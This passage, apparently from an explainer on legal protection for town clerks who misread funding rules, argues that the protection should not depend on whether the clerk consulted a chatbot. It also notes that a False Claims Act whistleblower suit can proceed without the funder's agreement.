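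The protection also shouldn't depend on having used AI. A clerk who misread a rule after asking a neighboring town deserves the same treatment as one who misread it after asking a chatbot, if both checked the text equally carefully. If only AI users were protected, towns would have a reason to consult a chatbot just to qualify.

A funder's promise would not rule out a False Claims Act case, because a whistleblower can bring one without the funder's agreement. The town's record, like its chat log, could help either side in that case.
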